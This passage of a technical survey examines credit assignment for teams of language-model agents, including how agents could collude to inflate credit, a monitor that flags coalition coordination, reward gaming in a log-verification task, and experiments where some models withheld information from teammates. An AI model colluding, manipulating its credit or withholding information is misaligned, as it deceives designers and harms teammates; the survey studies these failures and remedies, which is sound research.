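A designer who knows which agents are colluding can treat them as a single agent, as Green and Laffont propose. In the project example, agents 1 and 2 would together be pivotal and would pay 20 for a project worth 10 to them. In the log file example, deleting both reports at once gives the pair a credit of 0.5 whether or not they use a code. But a team of ten agents contains 1,013 possible groups of two or more, and the designer would still have to divide each group's credit among its members.

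The designer could use a baseline that excludes teammates' reports, paying each agent for how much its report alone improves on guessing. A and B would then earn 0.5 each for plain reports and nothing for coded ones. But ten agents that had read the same file would earn 5 in total for information worth 0.5, and two agents honestly reporting facts that are useful only together would earn nothing. Subtracting a fixed number from the team's actual result avoids these problems, but it brings back the noise from teammates because each agent again receives the shared reward, minus a constant. Neither change would prevent collusion under VCG, because its payments also include the values that teammates report for the chosen decision.

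Shapley values always add up to the team's gain, so A and B cannot inflate the total, which stays at 0.5. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) says that Shapley values therefore distribute rewards with "no credit inflation or free-riding", but A and B may still be able to take credit from a third agent, C. Suppose A and B know the same bit, C knows another, and the team needs both bits to improve on guessing.

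| Reports from A and B | A's pay | B's pay | C's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Split into key and code | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| A plain, B coded | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Splitting their bit doubles the pair's credit and lowers C's. This agreement is less stable than the one under leave-one-out credit, because A can raise its credit from 0.167 to 0.25 by reporting the bit plainly. Like two sellers in a price cartel, A and B each have an incentive to break the agreement, though agents that work together repeatedly might learn to keep it. The cap also has the other drawbacks of Shapley credit, such as rewarding an agent for repeating a teammate's work.

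Forecasters can gain by colluding under ordinary accuracy rewards. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example in which three experts believe the chance of rain is 40, 50 and 90 percent. If they all report 60 percent, their total reward under the Brier score rises by 0.14 whether or not it rains. Neyman and Roughgarden prevent such guaranteed gains by subtracting from each expert's reward a multiple of the score earned by the average of the other experts' forecasts, along with a smaller adjustment. With three experts the multiple is 4, and agreeing to report 60 percent no longer changes their total reward.

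This rule keeps each expert's own forecast honest but discourages experts from helping one another. An expert loses 0.4 if it shares evidence that raises the score of the others' average forecast by 0.1. The rule therefore suits independent forecasters better than a team that needs to exchange information. It also allows pacts that every member expects to profit from but that could lose money.

Nakamura and colleagues tested a monitor on agents instructed to favour their coalition. The monitor read the agents' private channel and publicly posted any suspicious coordination. Across 40 paired runs, it reduced the agents' average advantage from 3.799 to 0.417. But it flagged any private agreement about who would do which task, harmful or not, so it could also discourage useful planning.

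Coded reports are harder to identify from messages alone, because honest agents with complementary facts also send reports that are useful only together. An auditor of AI agents can check what each agent has read. If both A and B had the log file, neither should have been indispensable. Such checks take time and computation, and if they are infrequent, the penalty must be large. If the designer audits 1 percent of cases and always recognises the code, the penalty must exceed 50 to outweigh a gain of 0.5 per case.

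Where agents review one another's work, the designer can also choose reviewers at random. In conference simulations by Li and colleagues, a ring of 20 among 10,000 reviewers got only 0.243 percent of its papers accepted through collusion under random assignment. The figure rose to 71 percent when the conference granted 30 percent of members' requests to review one another. Random assignment protects small teams much less. If the designer randomly picks two of an agent's four teammates to review its work, a single ally has a 50 percent chance of being chosen.

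Under a shared reward, every agent receives the team's whole result, so A and B each earn 1 whether they use plain reports or the code. They gain nothing by shifting credit, and a pact that lowers the team's result also lowers its members' rewards. However, the designer gives up the more precise learning signal that motivated difference rewards, and can no longer tell from the rewards which agents are useful. Agents with outside interests can still collude to pursue them.

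A shared reward also does not stop agents from exploiting a poor measure of the team's result. The agents in Luo and colleagues' experiment already received the same reward, yet they jointly accepted without the logs in 65 percent of episodes. Training on a different reward reduced this to 1 percent, with no detectable change in how often the agents solved their own tasks. The new reward gave an agent −1 for accepting without the log, 0 for rejecting without it and +1 for a correct verdict with it. This solution requires a reliable way to check whether the evidence arrived, which is easy for a log that must match word for word and harder for an agent's summary of what it found.

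## How is marginal credit estimated in practice, and does it improve teams?

A difference reward compares the team's actual result with a hypothetical baseline, such as the result without one agent's contribution. If the team decides by majority vote, the designer can find the baseline by recounting the votes without that agent's. In a team of language models, however, one message affects what the next agents write, and the same input can produce different outputs. The designer therefore has to simulate, replay or predict the baseline.

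Suppose a tester reports on the component, a reviewer reads the report and adds a comment, and a language model makes the decision from both texts. If the designer ran the reviewer and the model many times on this report, the team would be right 85 percent of the time. The table shows four ways to calculate the tester's credit, using made-up baselines.

| Method | What stays fixed | Accuracy in the baseline | Tester's credit |
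|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the report from the final input only | Everything else, including the reviewer's comment | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Delete the report and re-run everything after it | Only what came before the report | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Swap in other reports the tester might have written and re-run everything after them | Only what came before the report | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Ask a trained critic | Nothing is re-run | A prediction | Depends on the critic |

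Deleting the report from the final input gives the tester too little credit, as in the earlier example of a teammate who repeats the information. The two methods that re-run the reviewer avoid this. Deleting the report before the re-run compares it with having no report, which helps a designer decide whether the team needs a tester. Substitution compares it with the tester's usual reports, which helps the tester learn to write better ones. COMA's baseline also averages over alternatives, but a language model can write too many possible messages to list, so the designer samples a few.

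Other interventions are possible. Malenfant replays the same situations with and without an agent's request for information. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which looks for the step that made an agent fail, can also change a tool's output, edit the agent's history or switch models partway through.

A replay is accurate only if the designer can restore everything that affects the later steps. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trace Is the State* that this is easy when agents read only recorded text. If a tool gives random results, the designer can run it again, which adds noise but no bias. But if an agent has changed an outside database and the record doesn't include the change, the replay starts from the wrong state and the resulting credit estimate may be wrong.

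### Deletion bias

Let *Q*(*m*) be the team's expected result after message *m*, *Q*(∅) its expected result after a deletion, and *V* the average of *Q* over the messages the agent might send. The credit from deleting and re-running is then

Q(m) − Q(∅) = [Q(m) − V] + [V − Q(∅)]

In the example, 0.20 = 0.05 + 0.15. The first bracket is the credit from substitution. Chen and colleagues call the second bracket a bias and prove that running more replays doesn't shrink it.

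This bias is the same whichever message the agent sends, so it doesn't change which message earns the most, but it does matter when the designer compares agents. Part of the 0.15 is the real value of having a tester, but part may arise because the model has never made a decision without a test report. If a team trained to work without a tester would be right 72 percent of the time instead of 65, deletion overstates the tester's value by 0.07.

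Chen and colleagues measured the bias by blanking the first agent's message in a three-agent team that solved 150 maths problems. They examined 52 problems where the message strongly influenced the final answer and different messages led to different success rates. The bias averaged +0.02, but its average absolute value was 0.20. Some of this spread is probably chance, since each estimate used few runs. Replacing the message with a fixed placeholder instead of a blank gave similar results.

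A designer can also replace a message with irrelevant text of the same length. Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) did this in *Wrong but Useful* with messages that gave wrong answers but had appeared helpful in an earlier test. Keeping such a message raised the next model's success rate by 25.5 percentage points compared with deleting it, and by 20.0 points compared with replacing it with neutral text. About 5 points of the apparent benefit therefore came from having text in that position, regardless of its content.

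### Noise and manipulation

Any estimated baseline will contain some error. Let *e*(*m*) be the average error when the agent sends *m*. If the agent switches from *m* to *m′*, its expected reward changes by

Q(m′) − Q(m) − [e(m′) − e(m)]

If the agent can't influence an error in the estimated baseline, the error adds noise to its reward but doesn't change its incentives. But an agent that can make the designer underestimate the baseline can earn a higher reward without improving the team's result.

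Noise alone can still make a difference reward worse than the shared reward. In the earlier example with three independent tests, teammates added a variance of 0.077 to an agent's shared reward and 0.054 to its difference reward. That calculation counted a coin toss between disagreeing reports as half a point. If the designer instead runs the aggregator once without the agent, and the aggregator settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the difference reward has the same average but a variance of 0.134. The designer would have to average at least four such runs to make the difference reward less noisy than the shared reward.

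Another way to reduce noise is to replay both versions of the scenario with the same random events, so that their effects cancel in the subtraction. Moghaddasi's wildfire simulation did this. Using separate random events instead made the variance of the credit 934 times larger. Firefighting could never increase the burning in this simulation, yet 47 percent of the credits calculated with separate random events were negative. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies the technique to training language-model agents whose tools either always give the same output or return saved results.

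Manipulation of credit requires a different remedy. Suppose the tester sends its finding and then a confirmation, and the designer calculates credit for the confirmation by deleting only that message. If the finding is clear, the team is right 80 percent of the time with or without the confirmation, so the credit is zero. But the tester could first tell the model to ignore the finding until it is confirmed. The team would still be right 80 percent of the time, but without the confirmation the model would have to guess and would be right only 50 percent of the time. The tester's credit would rise to 0.3.

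Deleting all of the tester's messages together removes this incentive. So does Chen and colleagues' training method, which adjusts each message according to its own effect on the final result. Adding the instruction doesn't improve the final result, so training gives the tester no reason to add it.

A critic also gives agents a way to manipulate their credit, because it usually predicts both the team's result and the baseline. If confident reports have usually come before good results, the critic may predict too high a result after any confident report, and an agent could earn credit by sounding sure. The designer can prevent this by using the measured result and having the critic predict only the baseline. The critic's inputs must exclude the agent's message and anything the message has affected.

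### Mathematics teams

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* trains teams in which a Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver then answers a maths problem. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's score when it attempts the problem alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver's reward combines the team's score with its own solo score. The team's score counts for more when the Thinker has recently been helpful.

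The main experiment used four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, every model did better with this credit than with the shared reward, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Across all the test sets, this credit beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the method used extra computation to score the solo answers. On AMC23, a smaller test, one model scored 45.0 percent with this credit and 57.5 percent with the shared reward. With another training algorithm, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4 percent on MATH500 with this credit and 87.0 percent with the shared reward.

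There is also reason to doubt that the counterfactual produced the gains. The training algorithm makes several attempts at each problem and subtracts their average credit from the credit for each attempt. The Solver working alone has the same chance of success whatever the Thinker wrote, so the subtraction cancels the solo success rate, and the counterfactual contributes only random variation between solo attempts. The next table shows this for four attempts at one problem, before the method rescales the credits.

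| Attempt | Team's result | Solver's solo result | Shared reward minus its average | Thinker's credit minus its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The Thinker's messages in attempts 1 and 2 both led to correct answers, but only the message in attempt 2 earns credit, because the Solver happened to fail in the solo attempt paired with it. If the designer subtracted the average of the four solo results instead, the last two columns would be identical. Any real improvement over the shared reward therefore probably comes from another part of the method, such as the Solver's reward or the rescaling.

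Chen and colleagues reduce this kind of luck by continuing each message several times. In their two-agent team, a Reasoner writes two plans for each problem, and an Actor writes four solutions to each plan. If one plan leads to three correct solutions and the other to one, their average scores are 0.75 and 0.25, so the plans receive credits of +0.5 and −0.5. Each solution's credit is its score minus the average score of the other three solutions to the same plan. For the higher-scoring plan, each correct solution therefore earns 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33, and the incorrect one earns 0 − 1, or −1.

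The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each method. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 82.8 percent with replayed credit, 74.5 percent when both agents received the same score, and 69.3 percent with a learned critic. On three other test sets, replayed credit had no clear advantage over giving both agents the same score.

The 8-point gain on MATH500 came with a limit of 512 tokens (a few hundred words) per message. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model solved 88.5 percent of the problems before team training. Replayed credit raised this to 89.5 percent, and the common score reached 89.0 percent at its best reported point. Much of the gain under the shorter limit may therefore reflect better use of limited space. On the harder AMC23 problems, replayed credit reached 81.1 percent with the longer limit, compared with 76.9 percent for the common score. However, the longer-message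 experiment trained only one model per method.

Replaying used fewer training tokens than the critic-based method in this experiment, 120 million with the longer limit compared with 192 million. Two plans with four solutions each produce 10 messages per problem, whereas eight separate runs produce 16.

### How accurate replayed credit is

Better team results don't prove that a method gives credit to the right messages. Chen and colleagues checked this by ranking four possible messages from the same agent, using four continuations of each. They compared this ranking with one from 16 fresh continuations per message. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69. A critic trained on the same kind of replay data reached only 0.29. Two separate 16-continuation rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so 0.69 is close to the highest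 score this test could be expected to give.

Accuracy depends on how the designer divides up the available runs. If a designer spreads *B* runs evenly over *n* alternative messages, and the result after each message has variance *σ*², the noise in one credit has variance

σ²n² / (B(n − 1))

With eight runs, this is 0.5*σ*² for two messages and 0.67*σ*² for four. Team size doesn't appear in the formula, but a larger team has more messages to evaluate. Dividing eight runs evenly among five points in a conversation leaves fewer than two alternatives per point, which is too few to compare.

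Early messages in a long chain may also have little effect on the result. Chen and colleagues ranked the first agent's messages separately with each half of their replays. The two rankings correlated at 0.64 in a two-agent team, 0.15 in a five-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The first agent in the longest chain only restated the problem, so its possible messages were almost equally useful.

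Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested how consistently replay estimates credit when a single agent does household tasks in a text-based simulation. Zhang ran 27,520 replays in two independent sets to estimate how much each of 172 actions had affected success. Between the two sets, the estimated effects had a correlation of 0.74, but their ranks had a correlation of only 0.33. Only three actions had effects clearly different from zero. Replay can therefore identify large effects but does not reliably rank small ones.

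### Radiology reports

Marginal credit did worse than the shared reward in a system for describing chest X-rays. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) trained three agents to describe the left, right and central regions of an image and a fourth to combine their findings. All four started as copies of MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. The shared reward measured how closely the final report matched a reference report in diagnoses, other clinical details and wording.

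For the comparison, the integrating agent wrote another report without one regional agent's findings, and that regional agent's reward was how much the score dropped. The integrating agent kept the shared reward. The table shows three measures of clinical accuracy on two datasets. Higher scores are better.

| Measure | MIMIC-CXR, shared reward | MIMIC-CXR, marginal credit | IU X-ray, shared reward | IU X-ray, marginal credit |
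|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.316 | 0.292 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.556 | 0.518 | 0.516 | 0.478 |
| GREEN | 0.398 | 0.369 | 0.659 | 0.614 |

The shared reward also did better on all four measures of wording in both datasets. Baba and colleagues explain that deleting an agent's findings gives the integrating agent an input unlike those it normally receives. The credit then depends partly on how well the integrating agent handles the missing findings.

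This can make the credit a poor measure of an agent's value, but it doesn't fully explain why training went worse. The gap is the same whatever the regional agent wrote, so it shouldn't change which findings earn the most. Noise is a more likely problem, because the integrating agent has to write a new report for each baseline, and that report may be better or worse by chance. The subtraction removes some of the noise from the other regional agents, but perhaps not enough to compensate. A designer could average several reports for each baseline, and could sometimes omit an agent's findings during training so that the integrating agent learns to handle the gap.

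### Wildfire control

Difference rewards did better in Moghaddasi's wildfire simulation, where the burn score was 20.9 percent with them and 26.6 percent with the shared reward. A third reward, which paid each agent for treating land on or next to the fire, gave 24.7 percent. Difference rewards beat this local reward in all eight pairs of training runs, so giving each agent its own feedback doesn't account for the whole gain.

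Under the local reward, two agents that wet the same patch of land each get full credit, even if the water saves nothing. Under the difference reward, an agent gets credit only for burning that its own action prevents, so two agents that treat the same patch in the same way both get zero. Difference rewards still did best when Moghaddasi made ground crews carry water and let them start firebreaks from burned ground, with a burn score of 11.3 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the local reward and 21.2 percent for the shared reward.

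The replay covered only one step, during which the other agents' actions stayed fixed. It therefore measures immediate effects precisely and with little compute, but it misses later ones. For example, it gives no credit for a firebreak stopping the fire ten steps later. Replaying the rest of the episode would include that benefit, but it would also add more randomness to the estimate. Even 256 full replays per action were too few to rank one agent's possible actions reliably.

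Noise may explain much of the difference in results between these four studies. The two with clear gains controlled it, either by averaging several continuations or by keeping random events the same. The maths study with small, uneven gains and the radiology study both subtracted individual counterfactual results. The tasks and models also differed, so a direct test would have to vary the number of baseline runs within one team.

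### Useful messages and true messages

None of the four studies measured whether agents truthfully reported private information. The maths studies scored final answers, and both agents could read the whole problem, so the first agent had no private facts to withhold. In the wildfire simulation, agents saw different parts of the map but sent no reports.

The radiology study came closest. Baba and colleagues compared the left and right agents' findings with the reference reports, and each agent was much more accurate about its own side of the image. But they reported these scores only for the team trained on the shared reward, so the scores don't show how marginal credit affects accuracy.

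A message can be useful even when its conclusion is false. Yang and colleagues tested an engineering problem in which five messages all proposed wrong answers. One message contained a formula that gives the correct thickness of 7.00 mm but concluded that the answer was 1.73 mm. The model that read all five messages was right in 13 of 40 runs. Removing the message with the formula lowered its success to 0 of 20 runs, while removing a different message instead raised it to 19 of 20.

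Yang and colleagues retested 73 wrong-answer messages that had seemed to help one model, and 34 helped again. They estimated that chance would account for at most about 21. The result was less secure without one set of science questions, because 19 messages then helped again and chance could account for about 23.

Leave-one-out credit would reward the sender of the 1.73 mm answer because its formula helped the team. That is reasonable if the designer wants correct final answers, but high credit is not evidence of a truthful report. To test honesty, an experimenter has to compare what each agent saw with what it reported.

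## Do language-model agents share information honestly, and do incentives change that?

Language-model agents have behaved very differently from one another in experiments that controlled their private information and tracked how they used it. Some gather information for a teammate only when doing so raises their own payoff, some do so even when it lowers their payoff, and some withhold information even when sharing it would not affect their payoff. In most of these tests, the agents read about the payoffs in a prompt rather than being trained on them.

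### Withholding when sharing is free

In the main experiment of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ten copies of a language model play an office game for 20 rounds. The game has 100 pieces of information, such as department budgets, and the agents start with different ones. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and earns $10,000 for every task it submits. A public directory shows who holds what. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like for free, and a sender keeps its own copy.

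The researchers prompted every agent to cooperate and maximise the system's overall revenue. Sending a piece of information helped with that goal but added nothing to the sender's own revenue. A sender could also falsify the information, and then only the recipient incurred a penalty. The researchers measured how often agents answered requests truthfully, so a false answer counted the same as no answer.

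A simple script completes 204 tasks by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting tasks immediately. The researchers compared eight models with this script, running each model five times. They then tested two variations that each automated half of the exchange. In one, software sent all the requests, and the agents only had to answer them and submit tasks. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the script's total.

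| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

All eight models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current models withhold information. More capable models did not reliably do better. For example, o3 completed a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini. But eight models are too few to rule out a relationship between capability and performance.

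Even moderate withholding makes tasks in this game much harder to complete, because the four pieces for a task are useful only together. Agents running o3 truthfully answered about 60 percent of requests. If an agent lacks all four pieces and gets each with probability 0.6, it has all four after asking once for each only 13 percent of the time.

The researchers conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini fail mainly by withholding information, because they do well when the software answers requests for them and badly when it only makes requests for them. The evidence for o3-mini is weaker than this suggests. Its output fell by two-thirds when requests were automatic, even though it still answered 77 percent of them, compared with 95 percent in the normal game. GPT-5-mini completed half as many tasks when requests were automatic, even though it answered a larger share of them than in the normal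 game, 65 percent compared with 45. The software repeated its requests every round and sent them to every agent that held a missing piece, so the number of messages may have overwhelmed these models.

The agents' private notes are stronger evidence against o3. The researchers searched 8,807 notes for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3 percent of o3's notes, 8.1 percent of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1 percent of o3-mini's, and none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". The prompt had asked for something other than maximizing one's own revenue, and teams of o3 agents earned little by bargaining. Over 20 rounds, though, an agent that cares only about its own revenue might gain by trading information instead of giving it away.

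### A bonus, a protocol and less visibility

The researchers tried three remedies. The first paid agents a bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information they truthfully shared, a tenth of what a task earns. The second gave agents an explicit protocol: request everything they needed, send whatever others requested and submit tasks as soon as they could. The third hid from each agent its teammates' revenues, public system messages and its own earlier notes. This table shows the percentage change in completed tasks under each remedy.

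| Model | Sharing bonus | Explicit protocol | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +190.7 | +82.6 | +22.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | +74.5 | +99.3 | +48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +46.8 | +78.0 | +26.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +20.3 | +64.4 | +113.6 |
| o3-mini | +19.6 | +25.3 | +29.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +9.6 | +20.6 | +3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.1 | +2.4 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.7 | +5.9 | −15.0 |

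According to the researchers, the bonus helps models that withhold information, while the protocol helps models that struggle to carry out the task. Only o3 clearly fits this account. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which the researchers also describe as withholding information, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. Increased sharing explains only part of o3's improvement. With the bonus, o3 answered 69 percent of requests, up from 60, and submitted 77 percent of the tasks it was able to complete, up from 45.

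Limited visibility may have helped some models by making them less likely to compete with teammates. But it hid three things at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with limited visibility, perhaps because it had been using the information about everyone's progress.

The bonus pays the same amount whether or not the recipient needs the piece, so it is not marginal credit. Leave-one-out credit based on the team's revenue would pay $10,000 for a piece that made one task possible and nothing for a piece that nobody used. With the bonus, Gemini 2.5 Pro's truthful sends rose from 108 to 126 percent of the requests it received, so it was sending more pieces that nobody had asked for, but its completed tasks rose by only 1 percent.

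### Paying to warn a teammate

Agents in the office game already have the information and lose nothing by sharing it. In Malenfant's game, an agent must first give up some of its own reward to obtain information that helps only its partner. Two agents each have a case with several options. Every option has a visible value, but one is secretly unsafe, and only the partner can find out which.

The game has three stages:

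1. Each agent either answers a simple question for a reward of 0.35 or pays 0.10 for a query that reveals the unsafe option in its partner's case.
2. An agent that made a query can post a warning.
3. Each agent chooses an option. It earns 0.15 for choosing its most valuable safe option, and another 0.50 if both agents do so.

The table shows an agent's payoff if warnings are accurate and an agent without a warning chooses badly.

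| Agent's choice | Partner queries | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Answer its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do best if both query. But neither gains by querying alone, so both answering their own questions is also an equilibrium. An agent should query only if it thinks its partner is more than 90% likely to query.

A difference reward based on the two agents' combined payoff would make the agent less cautious. The combined payoff is 1.10 if both query, 0.40 if only one does and 0.70 if neither does. A query therefore adds 0.70 if the partner also queries and subtracts 0.30 if it doesn't, so the agent should query if the probability that its partner queries is above 0.3. The difference reward makes cooperation easier to reach here, but it doesn't remove the equilibrium in which neither agent queries.

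Malenfant tested 14 open-weight models and four leading commercial ones. GPT-5.6 Sol always queried, and its teams always succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 queried 90 percent of the time, and its teams succeeded in 78 percent of games. Muse Spark 1.1 queried 51 percent of the time, and its teams succeeded in 22 percent. Fable 5 queried 27 percent of the time, and none of its teams succeeded.

Models that obtained a warning usually passed it on correctly. With Opus, the partner received an accurate warning and chose correctly in 89 percent of cases, slightly below Opus's query rate. For Sol and Muse, the two rates were equal. This is encouraging but not a demanding test of honesty, because a sender that gave a false warning would have lost its own chance of the 0.50. Some smaller models queried often but failed at this stage. Gemma-2-2B queried 78 percent of the time, but its information led to the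 right choice in only 9 percent of cases.

Models also queried less as the cost of a query rose. Above a cost of 0.15, an agent can gain by leaving the querying to its partner, but up to 0.30 both agents would still be better off if both queried. Sol queried in 99 percent of cases at a cost of 0.15, 70 percent at 0.30 and 4 percent at 0.40. It therefore kept cooperating for much of the range where a purely self-interested agent would stop.

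Larger teams need more trust because every member has to choose correctly for anyone to earn the 0.50. With ten agents and a query cost of 0.10, an agent should query only if it thinks each of the others is about 99 percent likely to query. In teams of ten, Opus's query rate fell to 15 percent, while Sol's stayed at 96 percent.

### How much credit makes a query worthwhile?

Malenfant ran a second test to separate an agent's response to credit from its trust in its partner. A scripted partner always queries, and the team succeeds only if the agent being tested does too. The two split 1 point for success, with the tested agent receiving a share *α*. If a query costs *k*, the agent gains *α* − *k* by querying and 0.35 by answering its own question. It should therefore query if *α* is above

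α* = 0.35 + k

At a cost of 0.10, the agent needs 45 percent of the credit to break even on the query. The query benefits the team whatever the agent's share, because the team gains 1 point and loses only 0.45.

Each model made 3,015 decisions across a range of shares and nine query costs. Three models switched from answering to querying close to the predicted boundary, with an average error of 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Opus. The table shows how often they queried near the boundary.

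| Model | Share 0.05 below the boundary | At the boundary | Share 0.05 above the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

Muse and Fable queried more than half the time throughout, so they had no boundary to measure. Fable queried in 97.9 percent of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff. It answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so it wasn't confused about them. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping its partner from making an unsafe choice.

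Opus also fits the theory less well than its small error suggests. It queried in 46.3 percent of all decisions where querying would make it worse off, but in only 14.8 percent of those just below the boundary. It must therefore have queried more often in some cases where it had more to lose, whereas a self-interested agent would query less often in those cases.

Leave-one-out credit would give the tested agent the whole point, because the team fails without its query. This would put the agent above the boundary whenever a query costs less than 0.65. The results for Sol and Nemotron therefore support the prediction that enough marginal credit gets agents to gather information. Fable would not have needed marginal credit in this test, yet it rarely queried in the free game. Its generous behaviour towards a scripted partner evidently did not carry over to a game where the partner might not query.

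### A shortcut that made queries unnecessary

Malenfant next used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its own scored attempts and rewrites its instructions. This raised Muse's team success from 22.2 to 100 percent, but its query rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. The agents had stopped sharing information because they no longer needed it. In the games used for optimisation, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and three separate runs all produced instructions to avoid that option and choose the next best.

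When Malenfant removed the connection between value and safety, the success rate of Muse's optimised prompts fell to 12.5 percent, compared with 89.1 percent for the original prompt. When the lowest-value option was unsafe instead, the optimised prompts' success rate fell to zero, while the original prompt achieved 100 percent.

The Opus results show how a team score can hide such a shortcut. GEPA produced three prompts for Opus, and all three reached 100 percent success. One prompt made agents query every time and still worked perfectly when the pattern changed. The other two relied on the shortcut and failed in the same way as Muse's.

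A difference reward calculated on the original games would not have prevented this. Once both agents have learned the shortcut, a query gives up 0.45 without adding to the team's success, so its marginal contribution is negative and skipping it is the right policy for those games. To make agents value the information, the designer also has to change the cases they learn from.

### Crediting the query itself

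Malenfant's CREDIT algorithm (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer) changes both the games the agents play and how credit is assigned. It first makes several versions of each game that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options. With two agents there are four versions, and no fixed rule based on visible values can solve them all.

CREDIT then replays each version with and without an agent's query, regenerating whatever the query affected. The gain from the query is the game score with it minus the best score the agent could have achieved by answering its own question. If *h* stands for the version of the game, the agent's credit is

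Cᵢ = max(0, minₕ [G(query, h) − G(best alternative, h)])

provided that it queries in every version. This is a difference reward with a strict baseline, and it counts only the version where the query helps least.

The algorithm uses these replays to improve the prompts in four stages. The agents first learn when to query, then how to report what they find, then how to act on a warning. In the last stage they do all three together, and the algorithm selects prompts using credit, game scores and checks that each step works.

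With CREDIT, Muse and Opus queried, passed on the information and succeeded in every test game, including those with changed patterns. Smaller models improved less. On the original games, OLMo-7B succeeded 42.2 percent of the time with CREDIT and 2.9 percent with ordinary GEPA. It queried in 99 percent of cases, so most of its remaining failures were in reporting or using the warnings.

Marginal credit may have contributed little to Opus's success. In the final stage of all three Opus runs, the credit was zero, although the agents did everything right. Suppose both agents query and the game score, averaged over the two agents, is 0.55. If one of them answers its own question instead, the score is 0.20 when the uninformed partner chooses badly and 0.775 when it happens to choose well. Querying therefore raises the score by 0.35 in the first case and lowers it by 0.225 in the second. If the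 two cases are equally common, the average gain is 0.0625, but CREDIT uses the worse result and gives no credit. Opus must have learned from the varied games, the staged training or the other checks.

CREDIT also taught Opus to query whether or not querying helped. When the lowest-value option was unsafe, Opus queried every time, although replays showed that none of its queries improved on the best alternative. Querying every time might be a reasonable precaution for an agent that can't tell which kind of game it faces, but a team that pays for computation would want the agent to learn when a query is unnecessary.

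### Truthful bids in a VCG auction

An agent can also get a good result when it knows its best strategy only approximately. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested this with sealed-bid auctions for a single item, in which three agents were told what the item was worth to them. The winning bid equalled the bidder's true value in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout but in only one of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B, although the latter's bids were less than 1 point too low on average.

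With both models, the item always went to the agent that valued it most. The smaller model's inaccurate bids ranged from 75 to 100 for an item worth 90 to the winner. In the example values used to describe the auction, the next bidder values the item at 65, so a bidder making any of these bids would win and pay 65. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, but these inaccurate bids cost the bidder nothing, so it would have had no reason to correct them even after many rounds.

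The test shows that good decisions are weak evidence of honest reports, but it doesn't show that the VCG payment fails to encourage honesty. The researchers reported only the winning bids, and both models are small and old by current standards. A stronger test would include losing bids and cases where a small misstatement changes the winner.

### Newer studies

Research from late 2026 studies related problems but does not repeat the office game with newer models. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) describes language-model agents as still unreliable at combining private observations into a good joint decision. One difficulty is that agents need to recognise their own uncertainty and interpret that of others. Better incentives do not directly teach these skills.

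*Sanzaru* (2026) divides information, communication and the power to act among agents that solve puzzles together. Teams hesitated, failed to agree on a code, or sent messages in a form the recipient couldn't receive, even after the prompt described each teammate's limitations. Such failures can look like withholding information to a designer who sees only the result.

More disclosure can also make a group worse off if its agents have different goals, as Ui noted. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and told each agent to maximise its own gains. In a trading game, agents learned either how their partner ranked the goods or exactly how much the partner valued them. Learning the exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's joint gains from 97.7 to 90.8 percent of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1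 to 85.6 percent.

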